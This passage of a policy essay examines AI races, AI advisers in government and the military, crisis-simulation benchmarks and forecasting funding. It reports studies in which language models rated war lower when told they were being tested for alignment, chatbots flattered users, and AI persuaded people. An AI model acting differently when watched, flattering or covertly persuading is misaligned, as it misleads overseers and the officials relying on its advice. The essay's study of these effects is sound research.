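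Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power because they expect it to bring fairly predictable progress, which suggests decisiveness is high. Forecasts could make it seem even higher. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States greatly increased its spending and put more weight on speed. A tool that convinces leaders that powerful AI is close might have a similar effect, even if they learn nothing from it about their rivals.

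### The assumptions behind these results

Both models have a single winner. In reality, several companies release similar AI systems within months of one another, and any of these systems could cause a disaster. Losing by a month may matter less than it does in the models, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. But when Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both states took fewer precautions, because each gained less from its own caution.

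The competitors also can't make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that rivals can sometimes avoid a race if the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side has its own reasons to keep such a deal. Knowing who is ahead could help them negotiate one.

Greater safety always means slower development in these models, but some precautions also improve the product. A company that stops its AI agent from deleting customers' files makes the agent safer and easier to sell. Information about methods like this could reduce the danger without making any company fall behind.

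The models assume that everyone already knows how dangerous each cut in safety is, and this is the assumption that matters most for reasoning tools. Many advocates of these tools hope to teach leaders that they have underestimated a shared danger, but the models can't show what happens when leaders learn this.

### News about shared danger

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why such news could help. Two teams with an enmity of 1 think a disaster would be no worse than a rival's victory. Suppose they learn that a disaster would be much worse, and now value their own victory at 1, a rival's victory at 0 and a disaster at −1. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and victory is 1, a rival's victory is now worth 0.5, which is the same as halving the enmity. With a µ of 1, the risk falls from 67% to 56% if capabilities are private and to 42% if they are public, so openness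 also becomes safer than secrecy in this case.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they think a catastrophe would do little harm, they race. If they think it would do more harm, each may become willing to pause if the other does, and if they think the harm would be great enough, both pause. Racing is most likely when the countries are almost level and confident that superintelligence is possible.

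But news of danger can also make companies reckless, if stopping would not remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider a technology that remains dangerous after development stops. A firm then stops when:

growth in its profits from further development ≤ increase in yearly risk ÷ (discount rate + current yearly risk)

Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 10% and the yearly risk of its destruction by 2 percentage points, and the firm discounts the future at 5% a year. The firm continues only if the percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current risk. If the current risk is 5%, that threshold is 0.02 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05), or 20%, so the firm stops. If the current risk is 35%, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or 5%, so the firm continues, because a firm that already expects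 to be destroyed has little left to protect. Warnings should therefore explain how much danger a company could still avoid by stopping.

People may also pay more attention to their rivals than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

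The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% chose unsafe development about equally often. Players were substantially more likely to choose it after their rival had done so. Falling behind may also have encouraged unsafe choices, but the evidence depended on the statistical method. The researchers looked for both patterns only after finding nothing in their planned tests. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond to a shared disaster.

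*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models in a version of the same race and found that they behaved in more extreme and less varied ways than people. Scenario software that uses such models to play rival companies could therefore mislead leaders about how those companies would respond.

### News about compliance

AI company leaders have said they would slow down if others did, so they would need to know whether others had. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each can stop permanently, and the other learns of this after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race forever, because a firm that stops could fall far behind before its rival responds. A short delay limits the race when each firm trusts the other to act rationally.

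When firms trust each other less, faster news of a rival's decision to stop can make a race more dangerous before even faster news makes it safer. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, and racing brings disaster after one period on average. The firms could still agree to stop at the same moment if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 periods, it becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

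*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the firms think the danger is low, no amount of monitoring keeps them at the safe pace. If the danger is moderate, monitoring can, as long as a firm can't hide its progress for too long. Suppose the safe pace is half the maximum and a company can hide its best AI system for six months. By racing secretly, it could gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. An embedded evaluator who reported sooner would make cheating less attractive.

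To slow a race, monitoring must cover the behaviour that creates it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions from *AI 2040*. In the model, a research limit that applied to all three companies would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to about 4%. Safety audits like those in September's White House accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed.

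In Gan's model, the companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their technical discoveries immediately. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding, because sharing discoveries stops any company from getting ahead, whereas a published ranking only shows companies how close their rivals are. But real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use the discoveries without publishing their own.

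### What to tell, and whom

These models suggest that a toolmaker should treat different kinds of information differently, though none of them predicts what a particular chief executive would do.

| Information | Likely effect on competitors | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| How close the rivals are | More racing if they are close, less if they are far apart | Regulators or evaluators who can keep it secret |
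| How soon powerful AI could arrive | Possibly more racing | Governments that need to prepare, along with evidence of the danger |
| How bad a shared disaster would be, and what would prevent it | More restraint if stopping would help | All competitors at the same time, and the public |
| Whether a rival is keeping an agreement | More restraint if the news is fast and reliable | Everyone in the agreement |

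Reports that warn about the dangers of AI often also contain information about the race. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was a warning about automated research, but it also gave competitors reason to think Anthropic might be pulling ahead. *AI 2027* combined a warning about losing control of AI with a story about a close race, and Vice President Vance's remarks on China suggest that readers may pay more attention to the race. An evaluator could reduce this problem by announcing that at least one company had crossed a danger threshold, without naming it, but with only a few leading companies, rivals might guess which one.

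An evaluator can't solve the problem by publishing only large gaps, which would calm a race, because companies would soon learn that silence meant a close race. It would need to decide what to publish before seeing the results.

False alarms are another danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a moderate pace because a rival will start racing if it catches them cheating. A tool that wrongly reported cheating could therefore start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Companies should agree in advance how to check an alarm and how long to wait before responding.

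## How do AI advisers affect the judgement of the officials who use them?

Even accurate advice can lead to a bad decision if an official trusts it too much or too little. Many officials already consult AI, though mostly on smaller matters than how fast AI should develop.

### Who uses AI in government

Some ministers use ordinary chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion. When Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary, he asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Nobody has shown that a chatbot changed either man's decisions.

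Civil servants use AI more routinely. The British government's AI team built Redbox, which answered officials' questions about their documents, and closed it in December 2025. By then the Department for Business and Trade had spent two years turning its version into a separate tool, Assist, for staff who handle sensitive material. In a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial didn't measure whether their advice improved.

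In a study commissioned by the Foreign Office, ten contracted researchers used three AI tools on 19 evidence reports for the department (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*). Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44% were positive, 6% were negative and the rest were mixed. Of their comments on quality, 22% were positive and 28% were negative. They found the tools most useful for getting to know a subject and least useful for judging sources or writing. The trial ended in April 2025, and such tools have improved a great deal since.

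People who plan for the long term have also adopted AI. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum and OECD, 2025) surveyed 167 foresight specialists in 55 countries and found that two-thirds used AI. Of those, 63% used it to develop scenarios.

Armed forces rely on AI for more urgent decisions. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help staff find targets, and US commanders reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that, before that war, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering commercial chatbots to all its staff.

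### Trusting AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied the stated source, how well tested that source was said to be, and whether the recommendation was right.

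People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it than none. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate either way.

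The cadets' training may explain their better judgement, but nobody assigned it at random, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

Kahn and colleagues also report a figure that is probably misleading: both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust the bigger problem. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets received AI advice in 44% of five easier rounds, or about 519 rounds in total, and the researchers counted 516, which is nearly all of them.

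Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, who built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

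A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) suspected that people behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching. The reader cited reports that Israeli officers in Gaza had approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of these quick approvals were probably wrong. The experiment measured willingness to approve a strike, not whether approval was correct. Extra detail could also persuade an officer to approve a bad strike.

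Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. A human team might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could find 50 in a day. Armies don't have to attack every lawful target, and sometimes they attack fewer only because they haven't found more. An AI adviser could therefore lead to much more destruction even if officers judged each recommendation as carefully as before. The argument is theoretical, but a similar problem could arise in a ministry that suddenly had hundreds of plausible reasons to intervene in companies.

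Outside the military, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An official could therefore undervalue a tool's advice and still check the facts less carefully when the tool's confidence is high.

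People may also like an adviser without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants faced a decision that affected others. One group discussed it in a live chat with an AI system, another did so with a person, and a third got no advice. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did when the choice had real consequences.

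### How AI models behave in simulated crises

Officials need to know what kind of advice a particular model tends to give, as well as how far to trust AI in general. Crisis simulations test a model's tendencies without risking a war.

In a well-known 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, copies of a single AI model ran eight invented countries, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. All five are now obsolete. Most of them escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

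Newer models have also escalated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, in 95% of the games. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war broke out three times, twice because of random accidents built into the game.

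GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing. A human leader who relied on such a model for ideas might never see a compromise among its suggestions. But these models were playing leaders in a game with a winner, and they might suggest compromises if an official asked for advice.

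In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the details and asked every question five times. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended only threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

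The five answers to the same crisis question all matched in only 43% of cases. On a third of the questions, at least two of the five differed from the most common answer. An official who asks once may mistake a chance answer for a consistent one. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* had also swapped the countries in 400 earlier scenarios, because a model may recommend force to one government and restraint to another in the same situation. An official should know when the country's name changed the advice, though the change isn't always bias, since governments differ in what they can do.

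Testing a model before buying it may not reveal these habits. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. In half the cases, he told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

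The sentence also changed the models' apparent reasons. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, whereas civilian deaths mattered most for 12 models when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Their concern for civilians did not clearly increase overall. The scenarios were very simple, but the result suggests that a ministry should test a tool on ordinary work, without telling it that the work is a test.

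### Flattery and persuasion

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because companies train them on people's ratings and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering. Later that year Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Users trusted the flattering answers more, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to keep some flattery.

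Suppose a minister thinks there is a 60% chance that a policy will work. An honest adviser would agree with the minister 80% of the time if the policy will work and 30% of the time if it won't. If that adviser agrees, the minister should raise the estimate to:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

A flattering tool might agree 95% of the time when the policy will work and 90% when it won't. Its agreement should raise the estimate only to:

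(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 61%

A minister who mistakes a flattering AI tool for an honest adviser will be far too confident. Human analysts also sometimes tell their superiors what they want to hear, but a minister can consult a chatbot in private, with nobody else there to object. In Frontier Tech's *LLMs to improve decision making in development*, 12 Foreign Office staff described a habit of looking for evidence to support decisions already made, and warned that AI could make this easier. They also wanted a "critical friend" that would challenge their assumptions.

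A tool could also push officials towards a view they don't hold. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A system built to persuade can behave very differently from one that gives ordinary advice, so this result is consistent with the finding that AI advice left behaviour unchanged.

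Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a chatbot quietly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the 3,160 participants' views had moved by about 1 percentage point. When the chatbot argued openly, one conversation moved views by 21 points.

That is reassuring about a chatbot that occasionally adds an opinion while doing other work, but less so about a minister who asks directly whether to license AI models, because that conversation would be more like the open argument. AI companies also have a large financial interest in the answer. A ministry could reduce the risk by putting the same question to models from several companies, although the models might share some biases.

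### Does planning with AI weaken leaders' own skills?

The foresight practitioner who criticised automated scenarios on Forethought's newsletter also worried that leaders who left scenario-building to software might get worse at imagining different futures and feel less connected to the people who will live in them. They might also accept the software's four options without asking what was left out. Many senior British civil servants receive some training in foresight techniques, and a department might cut that training if software seemed to make it unnecessary.

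Nobody has tested how AI advisers affect leaders' judgement. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before they began using it and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed to this drop, and spotting growths is a different skill from scenario planning. Still, ministers may be more susceptible, because most have far less experience of scenario planning than these doctors had of colonoscopy.

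One reply is to use AI within a group exercise. *The Future is Coded* (Esposito and De Cremer, 2025) describes city officials discussing climate policy together. When they ask what would happen if they planted more trees in one district, a model quickly produces a new projection, and the officials question the assumptions and argue about the results. This would preserve the group discussion that the practitioner values, but Esposito and De Cremer offer no evidence that it preserves skill.

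Another reply is that many leaders never do such exercises because they take too long, so a quick session with AI would not replace one. The danger is greater in departments that already do them well. Their staff could write their own scenarios first and then ask the AI what they had missed.

### Who gets the best advice first

A tool that improves its user's judgement also helps users with bad aims. 80,000 Hours warns that, in an extreme case, a group with better forecasting or negotiation tools could seize power. It expects powerful people to get better technology by default. AI companies' leaders can already use models that nobody outside their companies has, and the organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview also had a head start.

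Regulators could fall behind the companies they oversee in using AI. In the World Economic Forum and OECD survey, 93% of private-sector specialists thought they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector. These figures are self-assessments, but officials also face stricter rules on confidential data. A company might use its best model to prepare for a negotiation while the ministry waits for permission to use an older one.

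AI advisers could also make it easier for leaders to abuse power. A leader planning something illegal normally needs help from officials, who may refuse or tell the press, but one who can get the same analysis from software needs fewer officials. To prevent this, the software would have to refuse such requests or keep records that someone outside the leader's control could read, because giving everyone the software wouldn't solve the problem.

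80,000 Hours still favours wide access, because it guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from mistakes or failures to cooperate. That guess is less reassuring about the few people in a position to seize power than about the average user. Wide access works best when people don't gain at one another's expense, as with better epidemic forecasts, which help everyone prepare. But giving persuasion tools to every political party could expose voters to more manipulation from all sides.

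### Which design choices have evidence behind them

| Design choice | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show the information behind a recommendation | Removed the extra distrust of AI in *Black Box Warfare* | May make bad advice more persuasive too |
| State how well the tool has been tested | Cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested | The matched public sample hardly responded |
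| Train users | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public | The training was not randomly assigned |
| Automate cases where the AI is confident, and show people its prediction in the rest | The best policy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment | Suits repeated tasks with checkable answers, not rare decisions |
| Ask several times and vary the wording | Reveals unstable answers in nuclear scenarios | Nobody has tested whether officials then decide better |
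| Make the tool argue against the user | Foreign Office staff asked for it | Untested on officials |
| Have users record their own view first | Could preserve skill and expose flattery | Untested on officials |

A department with its own tool, such as Assist, could test the last idea cheaply. It could require a randomly chosen group of officials to write down their view before seeing the AI's answer, then ask experienced colleagues to grade all the officials' advice without knowing who was in that group.

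## Has money spent on forecasting bought better decisions?

Funders have put large sums into forecasting without trials showing that it improves decisions, and in spring 2026 this led to a public dispute. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, had offered a prize for essays on how to turn forecasting into better decisions. One entrant was Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. He thought the question was backwards because people should start with a problem and then look for a tool.

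Abramovitch estimated in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to give and work, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could point to results from other causes, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but not to an important decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved. He argued that a funder that makes risky bets in the hope of a few big successes has to stop when the successes don't come. He suspected that forecasting kept its funding because effective altruists enjoy it.

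The total is rough. Abramovitch had written that the Swift Centre received millions in grants, but accepted the correction when Newport replied that it had not. The overall figure is still plausible, because another commenter put the largest funder's forecasting grants at $15.9 million in 2025 alone.

The answer also depends on what counts as forecasting. Abramovitch mainly meant collecting probabilities on precise questions. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed in the LessWrong discussion of the essay that this kind of forecasting has a poor record so far. He is more excited about work like *AI 2027*, which he values mostly for the new ways of thinking about AI it offers. Lifland also helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI progress. He said the survey wasn't meant to guide important decisions directly, and that repeating it in 2026 was a borderline choice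 even though it took him only 18 hours to set up.

### The forecasters' reply

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the influence is confidential, like the advice to AI companies described earlier. He said the institute had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. Newport said the Swift Centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Rosenberg says his institute mainly shares the details with its funders and asks them to judge the value of the work. The funders know more than the public, but they have already paid for the work and can't know what officials would have done without it.

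The public evidence is mostly citations. The International AI Safety Report and several newspapers have cited the institute's research, and the institute has targets for increasing its prominent citations. Citations measure attention, and the institute could meet these targets without changing any decisions.

Rosenberg thinks forecasting should be compared with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, whose influence is also hard to trace. One commenter noticed that his reply relied mostly on AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete for money with other AI safety work. Rosenberg broadly agreed. His comparison is a good argument against cutting forecasting while still funding think tanks on equally weak evidence, but it doesn't show that either is worth the money.

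He also wrote that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and he acknowledged the institute's failings. Experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and the institute had not yet identified whom to trust instead. Its forecasts needed detailed accompanying research, which often didn't exist. Too few of its participants expected AI to transform the world soon, so it couldn't properly test that view against more cautious ones. Forecasts of policy effects still didn't meet decision-makers' needs well.

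Other commenters gave examples that were easier to discuss. One said that research into the difficulty of growing meat in factories had probably moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against caging hens. Another doubted that the research had moved opinion in the right direction. Even if the money did move, someone would still have to show that it did more good there.

Vivalt, the economist who studied how policymakers respond to evidence, described a use with a clearer benefit. Researchers planning an experiment need enough participants to detect the effect they expect. For a simple comparison of two groups:

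Participants per group ≈ 16 ÷ (expected effect in standard deviations)²

If forecasters expect an effect of 0.2, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group. If they expect 0.1, it needs about 1,600. The forecast therefore changes the budget, and Vivalt says she would no longer run an experiment without one. In her research, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and five forecasters were enough to get much of that gain. But researchers design experiments often and want this help, which isn't true of most ministers deciding on AI policy.

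Vivalt also thought that organisations interested in forecasts spend more than $100 billion a year between them, though she expected most of them to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 5% more effective:

$100 billion × 0.01 × 0.05 = $50 million a year

At that rate, $100 million of grants would pay for itself in two years. If the improvement were 0.05%, it would take 200 years. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a big number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt answered that the 1% is a share of spending, which somebody could track. The improvement is much harder to measure, and the payback time depends on it just as much.

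### The call for better AI tests

Rosenberg's clearest public example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that models would soon score too well on most existing benchmarks for the tests to be useful. The results also indicated that progress on those benchmarks would not settle the disagreement about AI's effects on the world. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says the institute heard that the tournament had played a role, and the published call for proposals cites the tournament.

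This is better evidence than a citation alone, because the funder had money to spend and could act on what it learned. The forecasts didn't need to be precise, since the funder only had to know whether the tests would soon be too easy to decide whether to replace them. The tournament's findings about the disagreement may have mattered more than any probability, because they suggested that even a harder version of the same tests wouldn't settle it.

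But AI researchers could already see that models were getting too good for existing tests, so the funder might well have made the same call without the tournament, perhaps a few months later. Rosenberg says only that the tournament "partially inspired" it. The example also doesn't show that the resulting benchmarks improved anyone's decisions about AI. And the funder was already unusually keen on forecasting, so its response is weak evidence of how a ministry would react.

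### Forecasts that nobody wanted to hear

Adam Siegel thinks Abramovitch is mostly right about the lack of results but wrong about the cause. Siegel has sold forecasting platforms since 2006 and founded Cultivate Labs, which helped start INFER. He says his companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks, and that those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the forecasts, never because the software was poor or the predictions were inaccurate.

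According to Siegel, organisations ignored very accurate forecasts about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns. Acting on them would have required leaders to admit a mistake, defer to a process that didn't make them look good, or give up some control. Suppose a manager has promised the board a launch in June, and employees put the chance of that at 20%. The company would gain from hearing this early, but the manager might lose a promotion. The same problem arises with the AI company leader who bears only part of the loss from a disaster, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't solve it.

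If Siegel is right, forecasters' pay is weaker evidence against the value of forecasting than it seems. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, wrote that employers would pay good forecasters much more if their skill were really so useful. That follows only if the person who decides whether to hire them benefits from accuracy, and that person is often the manager whom an accurate forecast would embarrass.

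Siegel has a commercial reason to blame his customers instead of his products, and departing customers may have given polite excuses. He hasn't published the forecasts' accuracy or said how many of the 150 cancelled. But officials in the American interview study often blamed bureaucratic politics too. And because Siegel's customers had paid for a platform, they were presumably more interested in forecasts than most organisations are.

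He wants funders to spend less on accuracy and more on getting leaders to use forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools partly supports his complaint. It counted evidence of demand from decision-makers in a project's favour, but told applicants they could succeed without it. However, it also invited tools that explain forecasts or break vague questions into checkable ones. The Founders Pledge staff member doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. People interviewed for one of the charity's grants thought the main benefit came from writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open, with good forecasts almost a by-product.

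Siegel now puts probabilities inside descriptions of a few possible futures, because he finds that senior people think in those terms. He admits this doesn't fully solve the incentive problem. This format might make a forecast harder to ignore, but he has published no test of whether it does.

### Why did the main forecasting fund close?

Coefficient Giving announced its call for AI forecasting tools in December 2025 and planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on it. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, it said it was winding down its forecasting fund and would support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

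Neither notice gives a reason, but a shortage of money is unlikely. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, so it still valued measurements of AI progress. Coefficient Giving may have decided forecasting did less good than its other options. It may also have been short of staff, which it describes as the main limit on its work. A commenter on Abramovitch's essay welcomed the closure because forecasting grants would now have to meet the same standards as a fund's other grants.

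Forecasts may have influenced a major decision about Coefficient Giving's own spending. In March its chief executive wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected human-level AI soon had been much more accurate than he had. He also cited the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that most forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. By September the head of its AI grantmaking was citing experts' shorter timelines as a reason to spend more and decide faster, but attributed their own change of view largely to AI's rapid progress, the companies' revenue and daily use of the models. As with Mythos in Washington, seeing what AI could do seems to have persuaded people more than predictions did. The institute's research helped mainly by documenting that forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

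### Why simulations sell better than probabilities

Some forecasting companies have no trouble finding money. Mohamed Elrashid compares three of them in *Good Forecasts, Bad Products*, the winning essay on forecasting in Manifund's contest. Austin Chen quotes the essay in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026).

| Company | Product | Investment raised |
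|---|---|---|
| Simile | Simulations of how people and organisations behave | $100 million (February 2026) |
| Aaru | Simulated populations | $50 million (December 2025) |
| Mantic | Reports giving probabilities | $4 million (in the same fifteen months) |

Elrashid thinks all three serve customers who want a structured way to anticipate the future, and that Simile found a bigger market by presenting its product as help with decisions. The pharmacy chain CVS has used it to simulate product placement across nine thousand stores. A manager arranging shelves has to choose a layout, has the power to change it, and will soon see the sales figures. A forecast that demand has a 63% chance of rising leaves the manager to work out what to do.

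How the companies present their products probably explains only part of the gap. Mantic raised its money in a very early investment round, which is usually much smaller than the later rounds the other two completed. Businesses already pay for surveys and focus groups, so they can spend that budget on simulated customers instead, much as the American cities found it easier to change a letter they already sent. Investors are also betting on future sales, which may not come.

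Sales also don't show that customers make better decisions. A manager could buy a simulation to justify a choice already made, just as Siegel's clients welcomed forecasts that suited them. CVS could check whether a simulation helped by using the recommended layout in a random half of its stores and comparing sales. But a government can't run a similar trial of a national licensing law, so a simulation of how AI companies would respond to one could sell well for years without anyone knowing whether it was any good.

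Public prediction markets have also grown without an obvious improvement in decisions. Abramovitch puts their trading at about $500 billion a year and complains that much of it concerns sport and short-term cryptocurrency prices. Scott Alexander had predicted that large markets on world events would revolutionise society, but he writes in *Mantic Monday* that he doesn't feel this has happened. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) contrasts these markets with investing in a company. An investor who expects a founder to succeed can help by supplying money, but someone who buys a prediction contract still needs another person to act on the price.

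### What cheap AI forecasts would change

Rosenberg is optimistic mainly because AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Policy researchers could ask exactly what they want to know and upload confidential documents, which he says decision-makers especially value. The table compares each promised gain with the problem it addresses.

| Promised gain | Barrier it could remove | Barrier that remains |
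|---|---|---|
| Low cost and high speed | Recruiting and keeping human forecasters | Leaders may not want the answer |
| Forecasts on any question | Tournament questions that suit no client | Someone has to know what to ask |
| Use of confidential documents | Outsiders lack the important facts | Secrecy rules, and distrust of the supplier |
| Written explanations | Officials can't interpret a bare number | A convincing explanation can be wrong |
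| Thousands of forecasts to score | Too few results to judge accuracy | Short-term results say little about rare disasters |
| Many conditional forecasts | People tire of comparing policies | A forecast may still mistake a coincidence for an effect |

The gain from using confidential documents could matter most for AI policy. METR's work at Anthropic showed how much of the evidence on AI progress is private. A tool running on a company's own computers could use that evidence without sending it to an outside forecaster, though the company would still choose which documents to upload.

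A lower price leads to new uses only where a forecast was worth something, but less than it cost. If a team of superforecasters charges $5,000 to answer a question and the answer is worth $500 to an official, the question becomes worth asking once an AI system can answer it for $50. A large ministry probably has many such questions. But a forecast that can't change the official's choice isn't worth even $50, and a lower price would not have persuaded the leaders who ignored Siegel's forecasts to use them.

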